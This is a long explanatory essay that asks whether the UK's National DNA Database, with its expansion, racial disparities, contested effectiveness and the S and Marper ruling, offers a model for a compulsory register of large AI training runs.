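# Is the UK's National DNA Database a Model for a Compulsory Register of Large AI Training Runs?

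## What is being compared, and why?

The National DNA Database (NDNAD) is the UK police database of DNA profiles, short strings of numbers that laboratories read from a person's DNA or from traces at a crime scene. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, runs the database, which dates from 1995 and covers roughly a tenth of the population. A register of large AI training runs would be a government list of the biggest computations in which AI models learn from data. Some laws already require companies to report on models this large, and several authors have proposed registers for them since 2023.

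The UK's National DNA Database looks like a plausible model for a compulsory register of large AI training runs because it is a compulsory, technical national record that has operated for three decades. Whether its design would work for training runs depends first on what each register records.

### How the DNA database works

When UK police arrest someone for a recordable offence, which means any offence punishable by prison and some lesser ones, they can take a DNA sample, usually by swabbing the inside of the cheek. The sample contains the person's whole genome. The police send it to a laboratory that an outside body has accredited as meeting a published standard. Analysts there examine the sex chromosomes and 16 areas of the DNA, a tiny fraction of the whole. At each area a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one count from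 each parent, so the resulting DNA profile consists of 16 pairs of numbers and a sex marker. Part of a profile might read 12,15; 22,23; 28,30. Two unrelated people have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a full profile, according to the *Supplementary content* to the annual report of the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, which oversees the database. Identical twins do share one.

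In England and Wales, the police must destroy a DNA sample once the laboratory has a profile from it, and within six months at the latest, unless the law on criminal evidence allows them to keep it. *Was this an ending?*, a history of the destruction of the samples, describes how a permanent, growing collection of samples with data attached became a mainly computer-based resource. The profiles that remain on the database are measurements, made by a third party, of samples that mostly no longer exist.

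The database holds profiles from people and from crime scenes, and it is useful because the two can be compared. A new crime-scene profile is compared with everyone on the database and with other scenes. A new profile from an arrested person is compared with the stored crime-scene profiles, even if the police later have to delete it. In a full match, all 16 pairs and the sex marker agree. Traces are often damaged, so a crime-scene profile can be loaded with only four pairs and a sex marker, but a partial match carries less weight as evidence. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025) reported that 65.7% of crime-scene profiles loaded in 2024/25 matched a person already on the database. Another 220,535 crime-scene profiles, accumulated over the years, still matched nobody. Even a full match is usually not enough for a conviction, as yourgenome's *The UK National DNA Database*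 points out.

The database's crime-scene profiles matter a good deal for the comparison with AI. Offenders leave DNA whether or not they cooperate, and the laboratory measures it in the same way as DNA from a cheek swab. A list of people's profiles would solve very few crimes without crime-scene profiles to compare them with.

### Training runs, and why governments want early notice

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of numbers, its parameters, which computers adjust over and over as they process data. A training run is one continuous computation of this sort. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has covered. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, in operations per second, and the abbreviations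 are confusingly similar.)

Suppose one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for chips of the mid-2020s. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 50,000 chips about 58 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take them about six.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for risks specific to the most advanced models, and its developer must assess risks and report incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the finished model will do.

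It also gives early warning, because assembling tens of thousands of scarce chips takes planning. EU guidelines rely on this. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of expecting to meet it, and that the duty extends to the planning phase because large runs need an "upfront allocation of compute resources". The law firm Freshfields also advises that notice may be due before training ends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal that borrows from nuclear institutions, would have companies notify the government before a frontier run, describe their physical and cyber security, and later share the results of safety tests. Notice should come first because once a run ends, the developer has a model that someone could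 steal or misuse, and a government that first hears of it at the product launch is too late to ask how well the company guarded it during training.

A threshold may miss much of the risk, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a large training run as one above some compute threshold and calls restricting such runs an "imprecise approach" to reducing risk. Much of the danger may come from further training of an existing model or from how people run it, and better algorithms let smaller runs produce dangerous systems. The paper defends the threshold mainly because it is feasible, since states that distrust each other might still agree on it.

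Fixed thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A more basic problem, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed the run at all.

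### The registry proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of a national register for large models goes back at least to July 2023, when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They complained that policymakers knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and proposed a legal duty to register generative models above a threshold of size and capability. The threshold would be at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could hold the register. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and its data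 files.

The sanction was severe for such a light disclosure requirement. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so that customers would ask their suppliers for proof of registration. Deceptive or inadequate filings would bring substantial penalties and, at a minimum, removal from the register. The scheme imposed no safety requirements. Hadfield and colleagues expected most companies to comply and thought this was useful in itself, because the few that evaded such a modest duty would stand out as deserving a closer look. That argument depends on being able to detect the evaders, and the commentary offers little means of doing so beyond customers asking for proof.

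Fourteen months later Hadfield joined a much longer treatment. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out what an entry would contain and who would have to file one. In their example, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
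- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, for a model with training data or demonstrated abilities in a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

They chose these values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Developers would report compute to within 10% of an independent assessment and check their entries twice a year. A government agency would run the register with minimal outsourcing. Most of the contents would stay confidential, but business customers would have to check that a model was on a public list or face fines. Developers who failed to register would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a daily fine, although McKernon and colleagues, like the Carnegie commentary, put more weight on barring unregistered models from the market.

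They explicitly called for registration before public deployment and no earlier. They argued that early filings would be less reliable, since a developer cannot yet state the model's capabilities or how much compute later fine-tuning will take, and would create paperwork for experiments that never reach the public. They conceded that a model can do harm before release, through theft or through loss of control during testing, and that US regulators require registration of new drugs before clinical trials and of pesticides before manufacture. In the long term, they thought governments should also have insight into models during development, but they judged the administrative cost too high for 2024. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only in-house would therefore have had nothing to file.

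McKernon and colleagues also insisted that the registry was not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licensing, compulsory outside evaluations, audits of particular companies and mandatory off switches among the measures a registry could later make possible. Both statements can be sincere, but even a minimal register makes every later measure easier to introduce. The history of the DNA database is direct evidence of what tends to happen once such a register exists.

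### Developers, models and runs

A "register of AI" can list developers, finished models or training runs, and people easily confuse the three. Hadfield and colleagues begin by asking who is training the most advanced models, which is a question about developers and runs, but then propose a register of models. The choice of list determines what the government learns and when.

| The register lists | An entry begins when | Example | What it can miss |
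|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | a company enters the field or crosses a threshold | the registers of securities broker-dealers that Hadfield and colleagues cite | new runs and models by a company already on the list |
| Finished models | a company is about to release a model | the scheme of McKernon and colleagues | models that a company keeps for its own use |
| Training runs | a company plans or starts a run above the threshold | the advance notice in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | dangerous models from smaller runs or later fine-tuning |

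Training runs and models do not correspond one to one. A run can fail to produce a usable model, and a released model may come from one huge run and several smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published and had grown to at least fifty by 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues. Real laws also mix runs and models. The EU's notification duty applies to a model, but notice can be due while the run is still being planned.

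None of the three corresponds neatly to a DNA profile. A developer is most like a person on the database, since a company has a lasting legal identity. A training run is an event that lasts for weeks or months and has no built-in identifier that an outsider could read afterwards, so its entry would be the company's own statement, whereas a laboratory determines a DNA profile without relying on anything the arrested person says.

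Something closer to DNA matching may be feasible for finished models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a registry of fingerprints computed from a model's internal patterns when it refuses harmful requests. A regulator with temporary access to the internals of a suspect service could compute its fingerprint and look for a match among approved models. A match would show which family the model came from but not how much compute was used to train it, and the regulator would need to have found the service already.

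### A new comparison, and the features to test

Writers on AI governance have mostly looked elsewhere for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear weapons and nuclear power alone. For the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. McKernon and colleagues took their models from US registers of drugs, medical devices, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and from the EU's register of chemicals. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, comes closest to the DNA database. It contrasts the polygraph, a forensic technique that spread for decades with little oversight, with fingerprinting, which earned a more secure place in court through standards,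 training and reviews after mistakes. But the essay is about democratic oversight of new technologies more broadly, including early nuclear weapons and the gene-splicing research of the 1970s, and does not discuss registers. The comparison with the DNA database therefore has no established school of thought behind it and depends on the details of the design.

Four features of that design are worth testing, and the first is compulsion. Police can take a sample without consent from anyone they arrest for a recordable offence, whereas a company under a duty to register would supply the information itself.

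The DNA database also widened in stages, as Parliament enlarged the classes of people whose DNA the police could take and keep. A register of training runs may face the opposite pressure, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the compute threshold should rise over time so that it always covers only a few frontier systems.

The term "accredited access" could mislead. Accredited laboratories produce and submit the profiles, but neither they nor the police can search the database directly, and the police receive only the matches. Auditors of AI companies would need a different kind of access, to the models, logs and staff behind a register entry.

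The last feature is the three-party board, whose core members are the Home Office, chief police officers and the elected police and crime commissioners. The government's page on the *Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board* now lists several other members, including an ethics group, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Biometrics Commissioner. The core members all belong to policing or the ministry responsible for it, and the people whose profiles are in the database have no seat of their own.

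## How did the DNA database grow, and how much of the population does it cover?

The National DNA Database grew out of repeated amendments to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which sets out police powers over suspects in England and Wales, rather than from a single Act of Parliament. *Genetic Information & Crime Investigation* (Williams, Johnson and Martin, 2004) traces how the amendments changed whose DNA the police could take, whose profiles they could keep, and what they could compare those profiles with.

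| Act | Whose DNA the police could take without consent | Whose profiles they could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 | suspects in serious cases, and only hair and similar samples | no national database yet; people cleared of an offence could have their samples destroyed |
| Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 | anyone charged with, reported for, cautioned for or convicted of a recordable offence, now by mouth swab | everyone sampled, except people later cleared |
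| Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 | as in 1994 | also people acquitted or never prosecuted |
| Criminal Justice Act 2003 | anyone arrested for a recordable offence and held at a police station | everyone sampled, indefinitely |

### From serious suspects to everyone arrested

Parliament passed the 1984 Act before the police had used DNA profiling in a case, and its rules suited the technique badly. "Intimate" samples, which then included blood, saliva and mouth swabs, required the suspect's consent. The police could take "non-intimate" samples such as head hair without consent, but only if a senior officer had good grounds to think the sample would help show whether the suspect was involved. Early profiling relied on blood, so in practice a suspect could refuse to be profiled.

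In 1993 a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice proposed that mouth swabs be classed as non-intimate samples, as they already were in Northern Ireland, and that police take them from anyone arrested for a serious offence, "whether or not DNA is relevant to the particular offence". Williams and colleagues identify this as the first recommendation to collect DNA to build a database. Earlier rules had tied each sample to the case being investigated. As a safeguard, the Commission proposed that only convicted people's profiles be available for identifying suspects. Data from unconvicted people would go into a separate, purely numerical set for statistical work, under an independent body.

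The 1994 Act adopted the change to mouth swabs and went further than the Commission by replacing "serious" offences with recordable ones. That brought in about 60 offences too minor for prison, according to the government's notes to a later Act, *Destruction, retention and use of fingerprints etc*. The Act also authorised speculative searching, which let the police check a person's profile against traces from a crime without any reason to connect that person with it. This is the legal basis for the database's routine comparisons.

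According to the same notes, the police had to destroy the samples and profiles of anyone acquitted. Privacy International's *UK Expands DNA Database through the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act* instead describes the Act as letting the police keep some of this material as long as they did not use it in investigations. On either reading, the police were not supposed to be able to find an acquitted person through a database search.

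The database went live on 10 April 1995 and added 39,712 people's profiles in its first year. In 1997 Parliament allowed the police to take DNA samples from some prisoners, mainly sex offenders, who had been convicted before the 1994 Act.

The police and the laboratories were soon failing in their duty to delete the profiles of cleared people. In 2000 the police inspectorate estimated that the database held at least 50,000 profiles that they should have deleted. One of these led to a test case. Police had arrested a man, known in court as B, for burglary in January 1998 and taken his DNA. A court acquitted him that August, but the laboratory loaded his profile a month later, and it matched semen from the rape of a 66-year-old woman. The trial judge excluded the DNA evidence because the police had no right to hold the profile, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The House of Lords, then the highest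 court, said that such a strict reading of the law was "contrary to good sense".

Parliament then changed the rule the police had been breaking. The 2001 Act let them keep DNA from people who were acquitted or never prosecuted, and it covered the 50,000 or more profiles they already held unlawfully. By then, the Royal Commission's separation between convicted and unconvicted people was gone.

The same Act dealt with volunteers, such as local men who give a swab so that detectives can rule them out. Until 2001 the police could compare a volunteer's DNA only with traces from the crime being investigated, and then had to destroy it. Some of the pressure to change this came from the public. After a murder inquiry that sampled more than 4,500 people, the victim's parents led a petition with 9,000 names asking the police to keep the samples. Under the new law a volunteer could agree to join the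 database but could never withdraw that agreement.

The 2003 Act let the police take DNA on arrest instead of waiting for a charge. The Home Office calculated that the police arrested 300,000 people a year for recordable offences without charging them, though many of them had already given DNA. According to Williams and colleagues, this was the first of the DNA laws to provoke substantial debate in Parliament, and the House of Lords at first rejected the proposal. The minister, Baroness Scotland, argued that the police could not tell which arrested teenagers would go on to offend, so keeping all their profiles was a "sensible precaution". This justification differed from the one given in 1994. The database had begun as a record of people who were being prosecuted or had been convicted, and ministers now defended it as a record of people who might offend. From 2004 an arrest was enough for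 a permanent entry. A European court ruled against the practice in 2008, and Parliament narrowed it in 2012.

### Paying for growth

For the first five years, the police made limited use of their new powers because the Forensic Science Service, the government laboratory agency that then ran the database, charged forces for every sample. Most forces swabbed only suspects in sexual offences, violent offences and some burglaries. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, reportedly learned that at this pace the database would take 14 years to grow as large as the national fingerprint collection, and insisted on a plan that would take four or five.

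The resulting DNA Expansion Programme gave police forces money from April 2000, earmarked for collecting and processing DNA. In August 2000 Tony Blair, the Prime Minister, promised to raise the number of people's samples from 940,000 to 3 million by 2004. In its announcement, the Home Office described the 3 million as "virtually the entire criminally active population". Blair told police officers in Kent that "the civil liberties argument is completely misplaced" (Statewatch, 2000).

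With this target, the government aimed for near-complete coverage of active offenders, a group it put at about one person in twenty. The programme never aimed to cover the whole public, but the target is probably where the idea of a near-complete database comes from.

Even this narrower claim rested on a guess about how many active offenders there were. A minister told the House of Lords that the 3 million figure came from "theoretical modelling" and might change with further research (Hansard, 2000). The Home Office counted the target as met by April 2004, with 2.5 million profiles (*DNA Expansion Programme 2000-2005*, 2005). Williams and colleagues describe nearly the same total as roughly 500,000 short of the original figure, and add that officials had substantially revised their estimate of the active criminal population in the meantime. The category was also loose, since it included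 people who had been charged but not convicted.

A government can easily claim full coverage of a population that nobody has counted. A register of AI training runs would have the same problem. A regulator could count the entries, but could not calculate the coverage rate without an independent estimate of how many large runs had taken place.

Sources disagree about what the programme cost, mainly because they count different things:

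- **About £200 million** is the Home Office money announced for the years up to March 2004. Williams and colleagues give the parts as £34 million, £109 million and £59 million, the last of these for extra staff to examine crime scenes.
- **£186.2 million** is what the Home Office actually provided to forces between April 2000 and March 2004, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic Science on Trial* (2005).
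- **Over £300 million** is the Home Office's own later total. It adds what police forces spent from their budgets and runs for five years, to March 2005.

The largest figure is the best guide to what the expansion cost the public. Most of that money seems to have been spent on laboratory work. According to written answers in Hansard's *Genetics* (2007), processing samples cost between £32.6 million and £51.5 million a year, for a total of £222.8 million over the same five years. If the two sources' figures are comparable, about £80 million was left for staff, vehicles and equipment.

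The money quickly increased the number of profiles added. Laboratories loaded 228,088 people's profiles in 1999/2000, 466,555 in the first year of the programme and 586,026 the year after. The first jump came before the 2001 Act, so new legal powers cannot explain it. Forces were at last using the powers they had held since 1994. The Police Foundation's *The use of DNA in forensic policing* (2009), a briefing by a policing think tank, puts the annual intake at around 500,000 between 2001 and 2005 and around 700,000 after that. New powers under the 2003 Act probably explain more of this later increase. By late 2008 the database held more than five million profiles.

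### About nine per cent of the population

The National DNA Database held 7,490,730 records of samples from individuals on 30 September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. Some people have more than one record, because a police force chose to load a second profile or because they gave a different name at a later arrest. The Home Office estimates that the records correspond to 6,210,328 people.

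The Office for National Statistics' *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026) gives a UK population of 69,484,000 in mid-2025. Dividing one by the other:

6,210,328 ÷ 69,484,000 ≈ 8.9%

By July 2026 the database covered over 6.3 million people, or about 9.1% of the population. This is consistent with its recent growth of about 59,000 people in the six months to September 2025. Dividing the number of records by the population wrongly gives 10.8%, because some people have more than one record.

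Even 9% is slightly too high for the share of UK residents on the database. The database holds no addresses, so the Home Office cannot say how many of the people on it live in the UK. The total also includes profiles from police in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, which are not part of the UK.

More than nine in ten people in the UK are not on the database, but it became unusually large by international standards. The Birmingham Post reported that it covered 5% of the population in March 2005, when the next-largest national database, Austria's, covered 1%. Growth has since slowed considerably. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board reports that in 2024/25 laboratories loaded 335,933 new records from individuals, while 157,392 others were removed.

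Basic facts about who was on the database were hard to establish while it was growing fastest. The Register (2008) found that the Daily Mail had printed two figures for the number of unconvicted people on the database on the same day in August 2008, 573,639 in one article and up to 1.5 million in another. The Police Foundation's briefing cites an estimate of about 800,000.

Figures for children varied because they covered different groups. In September 2007, only 3.38% of the people sampled by forces in England and Wales were under 16, which would be about 135,000 children. The Police Foundation's figure of around half a million includes everyone who was under 16 when their profile was added, even if they had since turned 16, because their profiles were kept at that time.

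### How arrests shaped the database

Although the average is 9%, coverage differs greatly between groups. Most people on the database are men, because the police arrest far more men than women. The racial differences attracted much more criticism. Home Office statistics and census data indicated that by 2007 the database held profiles from almost 40% of black men, compared with 13% of Asian men and 9% of white men. In 2009 the Human Genetics Commission, the government's advisory body on genetics, put the share of black men aged 18 to 35 at over three-quarters. These percentages are approximate, partly because the officer who takes the sample records a person's ethnicity, while in the census people describe themselves.

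The database over-represents some groups because of its rule for entry, though nobody designed it to. If the police arrest one group four times as often as another, for whatever reason, a much larger share of that group will end up on the database, even if laboratories handle every sample identically. The 2001 and 2003 Acts made the effect stronger. Before them, the police had to delete the records of people who were cleared, so the courts corrected some unfounded arrests. Afterwards, an arrest alone was enough for a permanent entry, and the database reflected police decisions about whom to arrest, with no later check.

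The difference also affects who gets caught. Suppose that in 2007 a black man and a white man, each picked at random, had both left blood at a burglary. Police would have had a nearly 40% chance of identifying the black man from the database and a 9% chance of identifying the white man. Real burglars are more likely than the average man to have an earlier arrest, so the actual gap may well have been smaller. Matches then lead to further arrests, which widen the recorded difference between the groups.

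None of this settles why arrest rates differed. Keith Vaz, who chaired the Commons home affairs committee, warned in 2009 that the disparity would damage black communities' trust in the police. The National Policing Improvement Agency, which by then ran the database, defended the database by citing the murders and rapes in which it had produced matches. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a database can help solve serious crimes and still expose one group to detection far more than another.

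### The proposal to include everyone

One way to remove the disparity would be to put the whole population on the database. Lord Justice Sedley, a senior Court of Appeal judge, proposed this in September 2007 and wanted to include visitors to the UK as well. He thought the existing arrangement was indefensible because it kept a permanent record of people's DNA only if they had been in police hands. This brought in a disproportionate number of people from ethnic minorities and left out many offenders whom the police had never arrested.

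The fairness argument for a universal database has some force. Statewatch's *2 million samples on DNA database* reported in 2003 that Sir Alec Jeffreys, who invented DNA fingerprinting, had condemned the keeping of innocent people's profiles as "discriminatory". Critics also complained that the database had become an arbitrary list of permanent suspects. A universal database would at least not be arbitrary. An entry would imply nothing about the person, and two people who left the same trace would run the same risk of a match. Deleting everyone without a conviction would also remove the stigma from innocent people, but convictions depend partly on whom the police arrest, so some of the racial difference in who is on the database would remain.

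The government rejected the idea of sampling everyone as impractical and as a problem for civil liberties. In 2007 the UK had about 61 million people, and the database covered roughly 4 million of them. At the peak intake of 700,000 a year, sampling the rest would have taken about 80 years, even with no new births. More than 700,000 babies were born each year, so laboratories would never have caught up. Officials would also have needed some way to require samples from people who had done nothing to attract police attention.

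This objection would carry little weight against a register of large training runs, which would have far fewer entries. In one respect, such a register would be closer to Sedley's proposal than to the database Parliament built, since every developer whose training run exceeded the compute threshold would have to file, whether or not anyone suspected it of wrongdoing.

The civil-liberties objection is that a universal database, though it would treat people equally, would let the state trace everyone, including the nine in ten whom it had no reason to trace. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, concluded in 2007 that the likely benefits did not justify the intrusion or the cost. Jeffreys favoured a compromise: a trusted third party, separate from the police, would hold the profiles in encrypted form and reveal an identity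 only when a profile matched DNA from a crime scene. The government did not adopt that version either.

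## Did widening the DNA database work, and why was it cut back?

The government expected a larger database to solve more crimes, and it did solve some. It is hard to say how many, because officials mostly counted matches rather than crimes that the police could not have solved without the extra profiles.

### What the match counts show

The best official figures appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the judgment that eventually forced Parliament to cut the database back. In September 2005 the database held about 181,000 profiles that, before the 2001 Act, the police would have had to destroy on request. Of these, 8,251 (about 4.6%) had since matched traces from 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes. The serious offences the government listed add up to 578, about 4% of the 13,079.

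A DNA match alone does not solve a case. The Human Genetics Commission's *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009) explains that a person's DNA may be at a crime scene for an innocent reason or because someone planted it. In many rape cases the dispute is about consent, which DNA cannot settle. False matches also happen, and one led the police to charge a man disabled by Parkinson's disease with burglary. Helen Wallace, who directed the campaign group GeneWatch UK, wrote in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Keeping the right people on the DNA database?* that many matches were with victims or passers-by. Only about half of all matches led to a detection, meaning a crime the police count as solved.

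Even a match that leads to a conviction may not have depended on the wider retention rules. The government gave the European judges 18 examples of successful investigations. In ten of them, a suspect's new profile matched a trace from an earlier crime, which the police could have found with a single search before deleting the profile. The stored profile of an unconvicted person matched a later crime in only four cases. All four were rapes committed within about two years, so keeping the profiles for a few years would have been enough.

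The Home Office's favourite example was Kensley Larrier. Police arrested him in 2002 for possessing an offensive weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case. In 2004 his stored profile matched DNA from a rape, and he was convicted of it the following year. The Human Genetics Commission accepted that DNA was the only available link in this case.

### Did more profiles mean more solved crimes?

According to Wallace, the database more than doubled in size over five years, while the share of recorded crimes that police detected using DNA stayed at about 0.36%. This was mostly because police collected DNA from fewer than 10 in every 1,000 crime scenes, and about half of matches led to detections. Even with everyone in Britain on the database, police would therefore have used DNA to solve at most about 5 crimes in 1,000, compared with the 3.6 they were already solving. Wallace was a committed critic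 of the retention rules, but cites a Home Office report for the point that the number of detections depends much more on how many crime-scene profiles police load than on how many people's profiles they keep.

The larger database helped when the police had a usable DNA trace. The Human Genetics Commission reports that the chance of an immediate match for a new crime-scene profile rose from about 44% in 2003/04 to about 58% in 2008/09. But most crimes never produced a trace to compare, and adding more people to the database could not change that. The commission agreed with GeneWatch UK and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that the police would gain more by recovering DNA from more crime scenes than by sampling more arrested people.

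It also mattered who was on the database. The Home Office had estimated that 100,000 offenders committed half of all crime in England and Wales, and that the police already knew most of them. The commission calculated that this group would make up only about 2.2% of the people on the database, although it could not find the source of the Home Office's estimate. If the estimate was even roughly right, most new entries added very little.

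The police replied that nobody can know in advance which profile will matter. One officer told the Daily Mail in 2009 that "we have just one chance to get that DNA sample", and that missing it might leave a future rape or murder unsolved. The government added that the database clears innocent suspects and helps to correct miscarriages of justice. This is a reasonable answer to the 0.36% figure, in which a murder counts the same as a stolen bicycle. But ministers weakened it by often citing Mark Dixie, who murdered Sally Ann Bowman in 2005. The police caught Dixie after arresting him for a pub brawl, and they could have taken a new sample on that arrest even under much narrower rules.

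The commission concluded that there was too little evidence to show how useful the database was. It was particularly concerned that, fourteen years after the database began, nobody seemed to have deliberately tried to collect that evidence. It recommended building the necessary reporting into the system, which is far easier to do at the start. A register of training runs could record from its first year which entries led a regulator to do something it would not otherwise have done.

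### Denmark's 2005 expansion

Match counts cannot measure deterrence, because a crime that someone decides not to commit leaves no DNA to match. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) offers better evidence, from a sudden change in Danish law. Until May 2005, Danish police could register suspects only in the most serious cases, and only if DNA was essential to the investigation. The reform let them register anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more.

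The researchers compared men aged 18 to 30 charged in the two years before the reform with similar men charged in the two years after it. They left out the summer of 2005, when police stations were short of staff and sampling kits. The sample contained 38,674 men and 66,911 charges. The chance that a charge led to registration jumped from 4% to almost 40%, while the reoffending predicted from the men's backgrounds did not change. The database therefore probably caused any sudden drop in reconvictions.

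Reconvictions within a year fell by a little over 2 percentage points across the whole group. But the reform had put only about 35 in every 100 of these men on the database. If they account for the entire drop, the effect on each registered man is about three times as large. Anker and colleagues estimate it at 6.5 percentage points, from a starting rate of 15.3%, a 42% reduction. By the third year the estimated effect was just under 5 points and statistically much weaker.

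A database can also raise the number of convictions by helping the police catch people who would otherwise have escaped. To separate this effect from deterrence, the researchers used the date of each charge. If the police charged someone within three weeks of a crime, the laboratory had probably not finished its analysis, so a database match could not have led them to the suspect. A fall in these quick charges must therefore reflect deterrence, while a change in slower charges reflects both deterrence and detection. The researchers estimated that the police identified an offender 3 to 4 percentage points more often if he was on the database, and that a 1% increase in the chance of being caught reduced crime by about 2.7%.

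This is the strongest evidence in favour of a large database, and it partly answers Wallace, because the share of recorded crimes solved with DNA could stay flat even if registration prevented many crimes. The effect was also proportionally larger for first-time offenders, which supports early registration.

However, the Danish reform covered people charged with fairly serious offences, and England and Wales had been taking DNA from people at that stage since 1995. The disputed British changes added people who were acquitted or never charged, and the Danish results are much weaker evidence about them. Anker and colleagues warn against applying their results to the whole population.

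### Function creep

The database also came to be used for purposes beyond those for which it was set up, which is known as function creep. The Human Genetics Commission found that its purpose had changed over time and that nobody had ever stated it clearly enough. Police had gone from using DNA mainly to confirm a suspicion about a known person to using the database to find suspects. The commission thought function creep could be beneficial as well as harmful. It distinguished this gradual change from "function leap", in which a government takes over the database for a different and more urgent purpose.

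Familial searching is a good example of function creep. When a crime-scene profile matches nobody on the database, the police can look for people whose profiles share unusually many numbers with it, and then investigate their relatives. This works because a child inherits one number in each pair from each parent. If a man's profile includes the pairs 12,15 and 22,23, his child will almost always have a 12 or a 15 in the first pair and a 22 or a 23 in the second. An entry for one person therefore makes it easier to trace a whole family, including people who have never been in a police station.

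Police took the samples to identify people, but scientists could also apply to use the database for research. Wallace objected to genetic research without the donors' consent, including attempts to predict a person's ethnic appearance. The stored samples made such research much more sensitive because they contained the whole genome.

The law did little to prevent either use. After 2001 it allowed the police to use samples and profiles for any purpose "related to the prevention or detection of crime", which could cover almost anything they might want to do. The commission proposed a new Act that would list the permitted uses and make any other use a criminal offence. It also recommended destroying people's samples once their profiles were on the database.

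### S and Marper

Two people from Sheffield brought the case that changed the law. In January 2001 police arrested S, an 11-year-old boy, for attempted robbery. In March they arrested Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner. A court acquitted S, and prosecutors dropped the charge against Marper after he and his partner reconciled. Both cases ended on 14 June 2001, about a month after police gained the power to keep the DNA of people who had been cleared. S and Marper asked the police to destroy their samples and fingerprints, and the police refused.

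Three English courts sided with the police. In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life, and thought that any interference was "very modest indeed". Lord Justice Sedley, one of the few dissenters, would have made chief constables destroy the records of people they judged free of any suspicion. He later proposed putting everyone on the database.

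S and Marper then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, but it lets a state interfere for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime, if the interference is proportionate. In December 2008 all 17 judges found that the UK had violated Article 8.

The government argued that a profile is only a string of numbers, which means nothing until it matches another one. Doleac, who co-wrote the Danish study, takes a similar view in *DNA Databases Deter Crime*. She compares a profile to a US Social Security number and considers the loss of privacy very small next to that from surveillance cameras. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because the numbers can reveal family relationships and suggest ethnic origin. In its view, the capacity for familial searching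 was enough to make storage an interference with private life, however rarely the police used it.

The judges agreed that fighting crime was a legitimate purpose. They also accepted that the extended database had helped to detect and prevent crime, although the official statistics did not show that permanent retention was necessary. They ruled against the UK because they found the retention disproportionate.

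The "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the power troubled the judges most. Police could keep the DNA of anyone they had arrested for a recordable offence, whatever the person's age and however minor the offence. They could keep it indefinitely, and no independent body reviewed whether keeping a particular profile was justified. The rule treated innocent people the same as convicted ones, which the judges thought stigmatising and especially harmful to children.

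Other countries' laws also counted against the UK. Within the Council of Europe, the body to which the court belongs, only England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to have such a wide rule. Scotland kept unconvicted people's DNA only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and only for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The government argued that the UK was a pioneer and other countries' databases were less developed. The judges answered that a pioneer has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

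### The 2012 rules

The judgment did not itself delete any profiles. The Labour government first proposed keeping unconvicted people's profiles for six or twelve years, depending on the offence. Wallace quotes statisticians and criminologists who called the research behind these periods "a travesty of both statistical science and logical thinking". In 2010 Parliament settled on six years for unconvicted adults, whatever the offence. Labour lost power that May, and the new coalition never brought the rule into force. The coalition had promised to adopt the Scottish protections instead, according to *Destruction, retention and use of fingerprints etc*.

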